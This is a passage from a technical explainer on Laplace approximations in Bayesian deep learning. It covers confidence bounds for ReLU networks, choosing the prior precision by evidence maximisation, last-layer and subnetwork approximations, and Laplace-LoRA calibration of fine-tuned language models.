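which is constant because m and s grow together. Suppose a score has mean 3 and standard deviation 3, and both grow in proportion to the distance. Ten times further out they are both 30. The trained network's confidence is then within 10⁻¹³ of certainty, but the moderated confidence has only risen from 0.80 to 0.83 and cannot go any higher.

The limit does not depend on how good the probit approximation is. For very large scores the sigmoid is practically a step from 0 to 1, so the exact average approaches the probability that the score has the sign of its mean, which is Φ(|m|/s), or 0.84 in the example.

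The theorem covers two-class ReLU networks with a Gaussian over either all the weights or only those of the last layer. The version for all weights also linearises the network and needs at least as many weights as inputs. The covariance matrix must have no zero eigenvalues, since otherwise the score could grow in a direction without its standard deviation growing too. The Gaussian need not come from Bayes' theorem or even from data. If the network has no biases, the confidence rises steadily towards its limit once the input has entered its last linear region, so it never exceeds the limit there.

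A bound below 1 can still be uselessly close to 1. For the last-layer version, Kristiadi and colleagues proved that the limiting confidence is at most

sigmoid(‖w‖ / √(πλ_min/8)),

where ‖w‖ is the length of the last layer's weight vector and λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of its covariance matrix. If the length is 10 and the smallest standard deviation is 0.1, the bound differs from 1 by about 10⁻⁶⁹. The actual limit may be much lower, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

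The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the limit is correct. An input unrelated to either class should get a confidence of about one half, but the limit depends on the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation, which can take any value. Reaching one half would require the standard deviation to grow faster than the mean. In the 2020 experiments on pairs of similar classes, last-layer Laplace lowered the average confidence on greatly magnified noise images from 98.8% or more to between 50.6% and 67.5%. But it also lowered the confidence on ordinary test images, from 99.9% to 79.4% for a pair of digits. Moderation doesn't change accuracy, so the network still classified nearly all of those digits correctly and was now clearly underconfident.

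Kristiadi and colleagues studied classification with more than two classes only by experiment, with mixed results. On noise magnified 2,000 times, last-layer Laplace reduced the average confidence of a ten-class CIFAR-10 network from 98.7% to 17.4%, close to the minimum possible of 10%. For a network trained on handwritten digits, last-layer Laplace left the confidence at 99.9%, while a K-FAC approximation over all layers reduced it to 55.6%.

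*Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026) extends the argument to many classes under the extended probit approximation, with one variance s² shared by all the scores. The approximation divides every score by √(1 + πs²/8), which is temperature scaling with an input-dependent temperature. Far from the data, the temperature grows in proportion to the distance and the scores grow no faster, so the probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. This again requires the variance to grow in the direction in which the input moves away from the data, and it does not determine how far below 1 the confidence will settle.

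## Choosing the prior precision in modern networks

Every error bar so far depends on the prior precision α, and a badly chosen value can lead to poor predictions even when the curvature estimate is accurate. MacKay's rule for setting α assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss. Modern training usually stops before a minimum, and for many current architectures no minimum exists. Much of the recent work on α addresses these problems.

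### How α sets the width of the error bars

The posterior variance along a direction in weight space is 1/(λ + α), where λ is the curvature contributed by the data along that direction and α is the prior precision. If λ is 10,000, raising α from 1 to 100 reduces the standard deviation only from 0.0100 to 0.00995. If λ is zero, the same change reduces it from 1 to 0.1.

In a large network, the GGN is zero along most directions in weight space, because N training examples with C outputs give it at most NC positive eigenvalues. ResNet-50 has about 23 million weights. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and ten classes, at most 500,000 directions have curvature, so the prior precision α alone sets the variance along at least 97% of all directions.

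The effect of the prior precision α on a prediction's error bar depends on the Jacobian of the network's output with respect to its parameters at that input. If the input is familiar, the output responds mainly to parameter directions that the data determine, so α matters little. The output at an unfamiliar input may respond strongly to the other directions, in which case quadrupling α roughly halves the error bar.

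### Validation data or evidence

Researchers commonly choose α either by tuning it on held-out data or by maximising the evidence on the training data. Daxberger and colleagues consider maximising the evidence more principled, and note that some researchers also tune on out-of-distribution data. Both common methods can reuse the same curvature matrix for every value of α, so searching over a single precision is practical.

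MacKay's argument that a grid search cannot handle many constants has become stronger as networks have grown deeper. If each of 20 layers has its own precision, with five candidate values per precision, a full grid has about 95 trillion combinations.

Neither tuning on held-out data nor MacKay's rule directly measures how widely the weights should vary in directions the training data do not fix. Held-out data from the same source as the training data contain few inputs whose predictions depend on those directions. MacKay's rule sets the prior precision α to γ/‖θ‖², where γ is the number of well-determined parameters and ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights. It therefore estimates the typical size of the well-determined weights and assumes the others are the same size. Tuning on out-of-distribution data is more direct, but the resulting α may suit only the kind of input used for tuning.

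Choosing α after training leaves the network's predictions unchanged, but the trained weights are then no longer the MAP estimate, because they minimised a loss with a different weight decay. *Distributed Lag Neural Additive Models* (2026) sets α this way for a last-layer approximation and treats the trained weights as an approximate peak of the posterior.

### Updating the prior during training

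Immer, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning*, avoided the mismatch by adjusting the precisions while the network trains. Their algorithm is a version of MacKay's procedure for larger networks:

1. Train the weights for one epoch (a pass through the training data), using the current precisions as weight decay.
2. Every F epochs, compute the curvature at the current weights, with K-FAC or a diagonal approximation.
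3. Hold the weights fixed and take K gradient steps that increase the log evidence with respect to the precisions. For regression, adjust the noise variance in the same way.
4. Return to step 1 with the new precisions.
5. After training, use the final evidence to compare networks with different architectures.

Step 3 takes little compute because only the prior changes, so all K steps can reuse the same curvature eigenvalues. On larger problems, Immer and colleagues set F to between 5 and 10 and K to 100. They gave each layer its own precision and reliably tuned up to about 400 of these precisions in a residual network. With K-FAC and F = 10, training took about twice as long as usual, or about as long as training the network separately with two values of α.

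The table compares networks trained this way, using K-FAC, with networks whose settings came from validation. All predictions use only the trained weights, so the differences reflect better regularisation rather than error bars.

| Data and network | Accuracy, validation | Accuracy, evidence | NLL, validation | NLL, evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, fully connected | 88.1% | 89.8% | 0.347 | 0.305 |
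| FashionMNIST, convolutional | 91.4% | 92.1% | 0.258 | 0.233 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 77.4% | 80.5% | 0.680 | 0.644 |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 83.7% | 86.1% | 1.060 | 0.595 |

The validation results came from settings in earlier papers, so some of the gain may come from using one precision per layer rather than from the evidence. The diagonal of the empirical Fisher, a much cruder approximation, gave an even lower NLL of 0.464 for the residual network. But for the fully connected network on FashionMNIST, its NLL was 0.400, worse than with validation.

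Maximising the evidence matched or beat cross-validation on six of eight small regression data sets. On one of the exceptions, a set of yacht measurements, maximising the evidence with the full GGN gave an NLL of 5.89, while cross-validation gave 2.30 for the trained network alone and 1.01 with a Laplace posterior. Maximising the evidence with K-FAC gave 1.48, better than with the full GGN, so a more accurate curvature matrix does not guarantee a better choice of prior.

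Immer and colleagues also used the evidence to rank about 40 architectures per data set. The rank correlation between evidence and test accuracy was 97% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes), and 69% on FashionMNIST. They attribute the lower figure to small networks, which often had the highest evidence on FashionMNIST although larger ones were slightly more accurate.

### Estimating the determinant from part of the data

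Each update of the precisions requires a full pass through the training data, because the log determinant does not split into separate terms for each example. Computing it on a subset would understate the Occam penalty by an unknown amount. In *Stochastic Marginal Likelihood Gradients using Neural Tangent Kernels*, Immer, van der Ouderaa and colleagues (2023) avoid the full pass. They write the determinant in its Gaussian process form, split the training data into batches, and ignore the kernel entries that link different batches. The log determinant then becomes a sum over batches, and multiplying the term for one random batch by the number of batches gives an unbiased estimate of that sum.

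Ignoring the kernel entries between batches can only increase the penalty. If two training points have identical inputs, a prior variance of 3 each and a noise variance of 1, the determinant is 4² − 3² = 7 and the penalty, half its logarithm, is 0.97. Putting the points in separate batches gives a determinant of 4 × 4 = 16 and a penalty of 1.39, as if the second point added as much information as the first. Splitting the points causes no error if the kernel between them is zero. The estimate is therefore a lower bound on the log evidence, and larger batches tighten it.

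The same argument shows that dropping correlations between weights also gives a lower bound. In a test on 1,000 handwritten digits, the layer-block bound was almost exact, but the diagonal bound was loose and peaked at a clearly different prior precision.

The batch estimates made the approach practical for larger problems. On TinyImageNet, which has 100,000 images in 200 classes, earlier versions had required too much computation for a ResNet-50. Tuning one precision per layer from batches of 400 images raised accuracy from 45.6% with default settings to 53.0%, and lowered the NLL from 4.42 to 2.17. The batch estimates were also up to 25 times faster than the full computation for learning which image transformations a network should ignore, a setting that affects the curvature in more complicated ways. However, very small batches can make the bound so loose that tuning fails in the same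 way as it does with the diagonal approximation.

### Evidence at the wrong weights

People who want error bars for an existing network cannot retrain it, so they have to choose α afterwards. Antorán, Janz and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning*, showed that the usual formula can then go badly wrong. Up to a constant, it is

log evidence = −½ [α‖θ*‖² + log det(I + H_data/α)],

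where θ* stands for the trained weights and H_data for the data part of the curvature. The derivation drops the first-order term of a Taylor expansion, which is valid only if the gradient of the loss is zero at θ*. In practice, training uses noisy gradients and often stops when validation error stops improving, so the gradient is not zero.

The error comes from ‖θ*‖². At a minimum of the linearised loss, weight decay has removed every component of the weights that does not help to fit the data. Ordinary training leaves some of these components in the weights, for instance from their random starting values. Suppose γ is 100, the useful components have a squared length of 25, and the others add 75. MacKay's rule should give α = 100/25 = 4, but with the trained weights it gives 100/100 = 1. The error bars are then twice as wide as they should be wherever the data provide no information.

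The remedy uses the fact that the error bars come from the linearised network, not the original one. For any α, the linearised network has a convex loss with a single minimum, which an optimiser can find whether or not the original training converged. Antorán and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Train the network as usual, expand it around the trained weights θ*, and compute H_data there.
2. With α fixed, minimise the loss of the linearised network. Call the solution θ_lin.
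3. Put θ_lin in place of θ* in the evidence formula and maximise it over α. This problem is concave, so it has no misleading local maxima.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until both θ_lin and α settle.
5. Predict with the original network's output as the mean, and use the final α for the error bars.

This applies MacKay's alternating procedure to the linearised network, so it never retrains the original one. Step 2 solves the same problem as the refinement of Immer, Korzepa and Bauer, but refinement also uses the new weights for the mean prediction. Antorán and colleagues use θ_lin only to choose α, so the network keeps its accuracy. Strictly, H_data should also be recomputed at θ_lin, but doing so made little difference in their tests.

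They first tested the remedy on networks with at most 46,000 weights, for which they could compute the exact curvature. For a small residual network classifying handwritten digits, it lowered the NLL from 0.252 to 0.017. The remedy left the mean of the outputs unchanged, so the whole improvement came from the width of the Gaussian around it. In a toy regression problem, the naive formula gave error bars wider than the spread of the training targets.

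Antorán and colleagues compared the predictions under the naive and the corrected choice of α at many points during training. The predictions moved further apart as training went on, both with and without normalisation layers. This surprised them, since longer training might be expected to solve the problem by bringing the weights closer to a minimum.

### Normalisation layers

In a network with normalisation layers, the loss with weight decay has no minimum. Batch normalisation, for example, divides a unit's activations by their standard deviation across a batch of examples. Multiplying the weights into that unit by a positive factor k multiplies its activations and their standard deviation equally, so the output stays the same, but the weight decay penalty on those weights is multiplied by k². Reducing k therefore always lowers the loss, and k can approach zero without reaching it.

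Gradient steps lengthen the normalised weights because each step is perpendicular to them, while weight decay shortens them. In practice, k settles where these two effects balance, which depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the strength of weight decay. With a single α, these settings affect the error bars of the finished network, although they should not.

If k doubles, the Jacobian entries of the output with respect to the normalised weights halve. The contribution of these weights to the prior variance of the output, which is the squared Jacobian divided by α, falls to a quarter. The final layer usually has no normalisation after it, and its contribution stays the same. No single value of α can restore the balance between the two.

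Antorán and colleagues therefore recommend a separate prior precision for each group of normalised weights, which in most networks means one per layer. When k doubles, the best precision for that group falls by a factor of four, which exactly cancels the change in the Jacobian. They proved that the error bars no longer depend on k, provided one also uses θ_lin in the evidence.

If the final layer is linear and every other layer is normalised, the linearised network also simplifies to J(x)θ, with no constant term. This is because the output is proportional to the final weights and does not depend on the length of the normalised weights, so the trained output equals J(x)θ*. Antorán and colleagues found this version faster and more stable to optimise.

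The experiments used ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, with K-FAC. The table gives the test NLL for a network with batch normalisation and for one with FixUp, a weight initialisation that makes normalisation unnecessary.

| Evidence | Batch norm, one α | Batch norm, α per layer | FixUp, one α | FixUp, α per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, at the trained weights | 0.570 | 0.567 | 0.412 | 0.360 |
| At the linearised optimum | 0.190 | 0.194 | 0.249 | 0.193 |
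| Same, simplified form | 0.112 | 0.109 | 0.128 | 0.096 |

With batch normalisation, changing the weights in the formula lowers the NLL far more than giving each layer its own prior precision. With a single precision α, the remedy lowers the NLL from 0.570 to 0.190, and the simplified form lowers it to 0.112. Using a separate precision per layer then makes almost no difference. Separate precisions help more in a network for reconstructing images from tomographic measurements, where they lower the NLL from −1.79 to −2.24.

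The gap between the last two rows is harder to explain. For the network with batch normalisation, the simplified form should be equivalent to the full form, so the optimiser probably did not fully solve the full form, which is harder. For FixUp, the simplification is not valid, yet it gave the lowest NLL in the table. A convex problem with 23 million unknowns can still be difficult in practice, and these results depend on how well the optimiser solved it.

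### Rescaled ReLU units

ReLU networks without normalisation layers can also be rescaled without changing the function they compute, for example by doubling the weights into a unit and halving those out of it. Pal and Rai showed in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* that this rescaling nevertheless changes the α that maximises the evidence.

Their simplest example has two weights, f(x) = c ReLU(ax), with a and c positive. For positive inputs the output is acx. Let κ be the sum of the squared training inputs divided by the noise variance, and let q = a² + c². The data part of the curvature has eigenvalues κq and 0, so the log evidence is, up to a constant,

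½ log(α/(κq + α)) − αq/2.

Setting its derivative to zero gives α(κq + α) = κ, and therefore

α = ½ (−κq + √(κ²q² + 4κ)).

With κ = 4 and a = c = 1, q is 2 and the selected precision is 0.472. Rescaling by 2 gives a = 2 and c = ½, which leaves the product ac and all the predictions unchanged. But q rises to 4.25 and the selected precision drops to 0.232.

The error bars barely change. The predictive variance at x = 1, q/(κq + α), rises from 0.236 to 0.247. Halving α doubles the variance in the direction the data do not constrain, but that direction has no first-order effect on the output here.

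Larger networks do not have this protection. In the |x| network of the Gaussian process section, a separate hidden unit handles negative inputs. With no negative inputs in the training data and α = 1, the variance at x = −1 was 3. Doubling the weights into that unit and halving the weight out of it raises this variance to 4.5 with α unchanged.

The remedy of Antorán and colleagues would make the two-weight model consistent. If the data lie exactly on the line y = x, it selects α = 0.533 before the rescaling and α = 1.133 after it, and the predictive variance is 0.234 in both cases. This works because rescaling the only hidden unit multiplies the whole kernel by a constant, which a change in α can offset. Rescaling many units by different factors changes the kernel's shape, and a single α cannot correct for that.

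Pal and Rai instead convert the network to a standard form before fitting the Laplace approximation. For each hidden unit, let s be the length of the vector of incoming weights, including the bias, and t the length of the vector of outgoing weights. They rescale the units until

s^(1−b) = t^b

for every unit, where b is a number between 0 and 1. With b = 0 the incoming weights have length 1, with b = 1 the outgoing weights do, and with b = ½ the two lengths are equal. All rescaled copies of a network end up in the same standard form, so they get the same α and the same error bars. In the two-weight model with b = ½, the copy with a = 2 and c = ½ returns to a = c = 1. Adjusting one unit disturbs its neighbours, so the procedure sweeps through the network repeatedly. Pal and Rai have no general proof that this converges, but it always did within 200 sweeps. They choose b by maximising the evidence.

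The method was tested on 20 randomly rescaled copies of one FashionMNIST network. With the standard procedure, the selected precisions differed between copies by up to a factor of 4.1, and the predicted probability of a class for the same image differed by up to 0.26. Using the standard form removed these differences and gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.039, compared with an average of 0.068 for the standard procedure.

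Random rescaling is a harsher test than ordinary use. When Pal and Rai retrained the network 20 times from scratch, the selected precision varied by only about 2%. However, a precision can be selected consistently and still be a poor choice. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, which they had not rescaled, the standard procedure with K-FAC gave an average confidence of 52.6% at an accuracy of 77.4%. Converting the network first raised the confidence to 64.3% and cut the ECE from 0.248 to 0.130, but the network was still clearly underconfident.

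Incomplete training is part of the cause here too. At a true minimum of a loss with uniform weight decay, s and t are equal for every unit, because otherwise rescaling would reduce the penalty without changing the fit. Pal and Rai trained the convolutional network with very weak weight decay, which pulls the lengths together only slowly. On CIFAR-100 they applied last-layer Laplace to residual networks that were already close to balanced, and the conversion did not help. For networks with normalisation layers, they can use the method only with last-layer Laplace.

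### Does high evidence mean good predictions?

Rescaling also affects comparisons between networks. Pal and Rai trained two fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, one with 64 units per hidden layer and the other with 128. In standard form, the narrower network's log evidence was 12,400 higher. When they rescaled the narrower network strongly and the wider one mildly, the wider network had the higher evidence in all 400 comparisons, although rescaling changed neither network's predictions.

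Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, have a more basic objection. The evidence is the probability that the model would have produced the training data before seeing any of them. Users care about how well the model predicts new data after training. The product rule makes the difference visible:

log p(D) = log p(first example) + log p(second | first) + … + log p(last | all the others).

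The last predictive terms in the log evidence resemble a test on new data. The first terms measure how well the model predicts after being fitted to almost no data, and they count just as much. A flexible model whose predictions are poor at first but improve quickly with more data can therefore have low evidence and still end up with excellent predictions.

Lotfi and colleagues illustrate this with 100 noisy points from a sum of sine and cosine waves of nine frequencies. A model with only the three lowest frequencies had a log evidence of 53.8, while one with all nine had 28.9 but fitted the true function much better. The three-frequency model had higher evidence until there were 297 points. This was partly because the prior gave all frequencies the same typical size, while the true high-frequency waves were small. With a prior that matched the true sizes, the nine-frequency model had high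 evidence and predicted equally well. MacKay recommended using such mismatches to find better assumptions, but Lotfi and colleagues warn that repeatedly searching for models with higher evidence can cause overfitting.

They then repeated the 2021 architecture comparison with 25 convolutional and residual networks. When every network had a high precision of 100, evidence and test accuracy were positively correlated. At lower precisions the correlation became negative, although accuracy hardly changed. The Occam penalty explains this, because each direction that the data determine well adds about ½ log(λ/α) to it. Dividing the precision α by 100 therefore increases the penalty by 2.3 per direction. A larger network usually has more such directions, so its evidence falls more, even if its predictions are better.

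The correlation was positive again when they optimised the precisions for each network, as Immer and colleagues had done. The 97% correlation of 2021 and the negative ones of 2022 are compatible because they come from different treatments of the prior. But optimising a single precision per network was not always enough, as the correlation among the plain convolutional networks was still negative. Nobody has a rule for how many precisions to optimise.

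Laplace's method also introduces an error because it covers only one peak of the posterior. Lotfi and colleagues consider data with mean sin(w) and a uniform prior on w. Widening the prior brings in more values of w that fit equally well, so the true evidence stays roughly constant. The Laplace estimate includes only one of these peaks, so it falls steadily as the prior widens. In a network with many good minima, this error biases the choice towards narrow priors and narrow error bars.

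Their alternative, the *conditional* evidence, leaves out the early terms of the sum. One fits the posterior to part of the training data and computes the joint probability of the rest. The conditional evidence correlated positively with accuracy at both high and low precisions. However, it is close to a validation score and loses the advantage of using all the data for fitting.

Other assessments are more favourable. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) acknowledges the problem of multiple minima but concludes that the evidence predicts test performance reasonably well. *Disentangling the Gauss-Newton Method and Approximate Inference for Neural Networks* (2020) found that the evidence selected precisions between 0.3 and 2, the same range that gave the best test likelihood. Researchers still use the evidence to compare architectures, as in *Evidence-Guided Neural Architecture Selection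 under Uncertainty for Subject-Specific Blood Glucose Forecasting* (2026).

The evidence method has had mixed results in getting networks' probabilities right, which is a separate problem from ranking networks by accuracy. In the 2021 experiments, a residual network trained with the method on CIFAR-10 had a lower ECE than the baseline. Last-layer Laplace with an evidence-based α lowered the NLL of Pal and Rai's CIFAR-100 ResNet-50 from 0.880 to 0.759. But their convolutional network was underconfident by 25 percentage points under the standard procedure and by 13 after the correction. A small validation set is enough to catch errors of this size, since with 500 held-out images the measured accuracy of that network would have a standard error of about two points.

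## Treating only some weights as uncertain

Even with K-FAC, a Laplace approximation over all the weights stores two matrices per layer, and the linearised prediction needs the derivative of every output with respect to every weight. Fixing most weights at their trained values and giving only a small group a Gaussian greatly reduces both the storage and the computation. The error bars then omit any uncertainty that the fixed weights would have contributed, so the choice of group matters.

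### The last layer

The final layer of most networks is linear. The earlier layers turn an input x into a vector of d numbers, its *features* φ(x), and a network with one output returns

f(x) = wᵀφ(x).

Last-layer Laplace puts a Gaussian over w and treats every other weight as known. The Jacobian of f with respect to w is the feature vector φ(x), which the network computes anyway. The second derivatives are zero, so the Hessian equals the GGN and the first-order expansion in w is the network itself. As Daxberger and colleagues note in *Laplace Redux*, the linearised prediction is therefore exact, so sampled and linearised predictions agree.

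For regression with known noise, the posterior over w is also exactly Gaussian given the features. For classification it is not, so the error from approximating it as Gaussian remains. But the loss is convex in the final weights, so it is easy to refit them to their true minimum for any prior precision.

With noise variance σ² and one output, the method takes four steps:

1. Run each training input through the network once and record its features. This needs no backward passes.
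2. Add up the outer products φ(xₙ)φ(xₙ)ᵀ and divide the sum by σ².
3. Add α to the diagonal and invert the resulting d × d matrix.
4. For a new input, compute the features and the prediction in one forward pass, then the variance φ(x)ᵀH⁻¹φ(x).

With 512 features the matrix takes about one megabyte. A classifier has a separate weight vector for each class, so ten classes need 105 megabytes. With 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, the full matrix would take 17 terabytes, but K-FAC reduces it to 21 megabytes.

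A small example has three training points with features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), targets 1, 2 and 3, and σ² = α = 1. The outer products of the features sum to a matrix with 2 on the diagonal and 1 off it. Adding α to the diagonal gives H, which has 3 on the diagonal and 1 off it. Its inverse has 0.375 on the diagonal and −0.125 off it, and the best weights are 0.875 and 1.375. For an input with features (1, 1), the prediction is 2.25 with variance 0.5. For features (3, 0), the prediction is 2.63, and the variance is higher, at 3.38, because the input lies well beyond the training features. Adding the noise variance σ² gives variances of 1.5 and 4.38 for new target values at these inputs.

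The software library that accompanies *Laplace Redux* uses this method by default because it takes little computation. The bound on ReLU confidence also holds for this method.

### What fixed features leave out

The variance depends on the input only through φ(x). Any input that the network maps to (1, 1) in the example gets the prediction 2.25 and the variance 0.5, even if it looks nothing like the training data. Training a network to tell cats from dogs doesn't require it to learn features that distinguish a pizza from either, so it may map a pizza to features similar to a cat's and give it a similar variance.

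The earlier network that computes |x| gives a numerical example of the loss. Its features are max(0, x) and max(0, −x). With one training point at x = 1, noise variance 0.1 and α = 1, the variances are as follows.

| Input | Last layer only | All weights |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 3.19 |

For the same α, the last-layer variance cannot exceed the variance with all weights uncertain, because the full model includes every source of variation in the last-layer model and adds more. Here the difference comes mainly from the hidden biases, which determine where each unit switches on. Lowering α to 1/3 makes the columns agree at x = 1 and x = −1, but the last-layer variance is still only 0.87 at x = 3 and 0.02 at x = 0.5.

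*Amortized Probabilistic Retrieval of Atmospheric CO2 from OCO-2 Spectra Using Deep Learning* (2026) applied last-layer Laplace to a network that estimates carbon dioxide from satellite measurements. The last-layer variance was small compared with the variance of the network's errors on validation data, so nearly all of the reported uncertainty came from those errors. A small last-layer variance is correct if the features are good and the data plentiful, but it would also be small if the features were wrong, because the method holds them fixed.

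Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, argue that linearising in only the last layer rarely loses anything that matters in practice. They compared it with linearising in all layers, both in theory and by experiment. The theory concerns randomly initialised networks whose width grows in proportion to the amount of data, and compares the evidence of the Gaussian processes equivalent to the two linearised models. Linearising in all layers had an advantage only when the training examples far outnumbered the units in a layer, and in experiments this advantage disappeared after training.

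On regression, classification and language tasks, treating only the last layer as uncertain worked as well as linearising the whole network, and often did almost as well as an ensemble of separately trained networks. Wilson and colleagues sampled from both models with the same algorithm, without diagonal or K-FAC approximations, so a crude approximation of the curvature does not explain the similar results. They conclude that epistemic uncertainty comes from how a network uses its features rather than from the features themselves.

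This is the most direct evidence on the question, but it does not remove the difficulty with the pizza, because a benchmark average can hide a failure on inputs that the features confuse with familiar ones. Wilson and colleagues themselves cite researchers who disagree, including Watson and colleagues (2021), who suggested that the features can overfit the training data.

*Variational Bayesian last layers* (Harrison and colleagues, 2024) instead learn the last layer's distribution during training, so training can adapt the features to the uncertainty, though the features remain fixed at prediction time. *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026) points out that a classifier built this way can only express uncertainty about decision boundaries that are linear in the features, and proposes distributions over whole nonlinear layers instead.

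### Choosing a subnetwork

The uncertain weights can come from different layers. *Bayesian Deep Learning via Subnetwork Inference* (Daxberger, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2020) selects a small number of weights from the whole network and gives them a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix. The other weights keep their trained values.

This can work better than a diagonal approximation over every weight because networks contain many redundant weights. Take the two-weight linear model of the first section, with its twelve examples at (1, 1), and give each input two weights instead of one:

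f = (θ₁ + θ₃)x₁ + (θ₂ + θ₄)x₂.

With prior precision α = 1 and all four weights uncertain, the standard deviation is 0.29 at (1, 1) and 2 at the unfamiliar input (1, −1). A diagonal approximation gives 0.55 at both inputs. If only θ₁ and θ₂ are uncertain, with their full covariance, and α is halved to compensate for fixing the other two weights, the standard deviations are exactly the same as with all four uncertain. Daxberger and colleagues use this correction in general, multiplying α by the fraction of weights they keep uncertain.

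However, the result depends on which weights are kept. Keeping θ₁ and θ₃ instead gives 0.29 at both inputs, because the second input's weights are then fixed. Daxberger and colleagues look for the subnetwork whose posterior is closest to the full posterior in *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Finding the best subset exactly would mean comparing too many combinations, so they ignore correlations during selection. The distance then reduces to the sum of the variances of the weights left out, and the best choice is to keep the weights with the largest variances.

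This rule treats each weight separately. In the four-weight example all the variances are equal, so the rule does not distinguish the good pair from the bad one. It also doesn't account for whether a weight affects the output. When Daxberger and colleagues estimated the variances with a diagonal Laplace approximation in an 18-layer residual network, the rule selected weights attached to ReLU units that never switched on. Such weights keep the prior's full variance but have little effect on any prediction. Estimating the variances from how much each weight moved during the later part of training avoided this.

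The final subnetwork had 42,438 of the network's 11.2 million weights, or 0.38%. Its covariance matrix took up 7.2 gigabytes, compared with about 500 terabytes for the full matrix. Daxberger and colleagues tested it in 2020 on rotated handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 images with 16 kinds of corruption. On the corrupted images, it had the best log-likelihood of all the methods tested at every level of corruption, although an ensemble of five networks was more accurate. On the rotated digits, the only method to beat it was a variational one, by a small margin. Randomly chosen subnetworks did substantially worse. A subnetwork of 1,000 weights, whose covariance matrix took up four megabytes, was still competitive with the ensemble.

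The image experiments do not separate the effect of the covariance from that of linearisation. The subnetwork method used the linearised prediction, while the diagonal Laplace baseline averaged the original network's predictions over 16 draws of the weights. Such averaging often fails for reasons unrelated to the covariance. A small regression test avoids this problem because every method used the linearised prediction. On data with two clusters, full-covariance subnetworks kept more of the uncertainty between the clusters than the diagonal approximation or treating only the final layer as uncertain.

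Daxberger and colleagues also found that applying the approximation to a small subnetwork of a large network usually worked better than applying it to all of a small network with the same number of uncertain weights. But the size of the matrix still limits the method, since 40,000 weights would be a tiny fraction of a large transformer. Faller and Martin use directions in weight space that can each combine many weights. They derive the best subspace for a given data set and report that their practical approximation to it generally outperforms earlier choices.

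### Low-rank adapters in language models

Fine-tuning a language model for a particular task supplies a natural group of weights to treat as uncertain. In *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), a popular way to fine-tune cheaply, the original weight matrix W₀ of a layer stays frozen and training changes only two thin matrices added beside it:

output = W₀a + BAa.

Here a is the layer's input, A maps it to r numbers, and B maps these to the layer's output. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the frozen matrix has 16.8 million entries, while A and B together have 65,536 when r = 8. Adapters for Llama 2 7B have about six million weights, compared with the model's seven billion.

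Fine-tuning is also where overconfidence is worst. Large pretrained models are reasonably well calibrated, but a model fine-tuned for many steps on a few thousand examples can memorise them and give every answer it chooses a probability close to 1. To reduce this overconfidence, *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2023) introduced *Laplace-LoRA*, which applies a Laplace approximation to the adapter weights after ordinary fine-tuning. According to the paper, the only earlier Laplace approximation for a language model covered just the last layer of a model with 66 million weights.

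Laplace-LoRA treats A and B as two separate linear layers and computes K-FAC factors for each. One factor in each pair is only 8 × 8, but the other is 4,096 × 4,096, as large as the frozen matrix, and storing it would cancel LoRA's memory savings. Yang and colleagues therefore keep only a low-rank version of the larger factor, which they build up batch by batch without forming the full matrix. They set the prior precision by maximising the evidence.

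Laplace-LoRA makes predictions with the linearised model. This suits adapters particularly well because BA is a product of two sets of weights, like θ₁θ₂ in the two-weight chain, where sampling the weights gave very poor predictions. Instead of sampling weights, Laplace-LoRA samples the answer scores from their joint Gaussian and averages the softmax probabilities. The extended probit approximation and the Laplace bridge did considerably worse, and Yang and colleagues think this may be because both ignore covariances.

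### Calibration of Laplace-LoRA

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on six sets of commonsense questions with fixed answer options. The table shows results for two of them after 5,000 training steps, with no validation data. These are the small version of Winogrande, which has two options per question, and OpenBookQA, which has four.

| Method | Winogrande ECE | Winogrande NLL | OpenBookQA ECE | OpenBookQA NLL |
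|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 0.312 | 3.15 | 0.161 | 0.99 |
| Ensemble of three adapters | 0.247 | 2.46 | 0.133 | 0.87 |
| Laplace, output layer's adapter only | 0.228 | 0.98 | 0.158 | 0.97 |
| Laplace, all adapters | 0.021 | 0.60 | 0.064 | 0.65 |

On Winogrande, the fine-tuned model was right 67% of the time with an average confidence near 99%. Its NLL was 3.15, far worse than the 0.69 from guessing. Laplace-LoRA reduced the NLL to 0.60. Stating 67% confidence for every answer would give 0.63, so the method did slightly more than lower all the confidences equally. Accuracy hardly changed. Treating only the output layer's adapter as uncertain helped much less, and diagonal curvature gave no consistent improvement.

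Laplace-LoRA and temperature scaling gave closer results. Yang and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training data for validation, and used it to fit the temperature and to set Laplace-LoRA's prior. Laplace-LoRA then had a lower ECE on five of the six data sets and a lower NLL on all six, but the NLL differed by only 0.01 to 0.05. Laplace-LoRA's clearest practical advantage is that it can work without validation data.

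They also tested the model fine-tuned on OpenBookQA with exam questions in other subjects. Laplace-LoRA made the model less overconfident on these unfamiliar subjects, but its probabilities were still not trustworthy. On law questions it reduced the ECE from 0.352 to 0.247 and the NLL from 2.12 to 1.74, but assigning equal probabilities to the four options would have given an NLL of 1.39. Laplace-LoRA also did worse than equal probabilities on engineering and health, and slightly better on computer science.

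Fitting the approximation added 1% to 5% to the memory needed for fine-tuning. When Yang and colleagues computed the curvature at ten checkpoints, fine-tuning took about 10% longer. They estimate that computing it once would add about 1%.

### Later methods and an independent test

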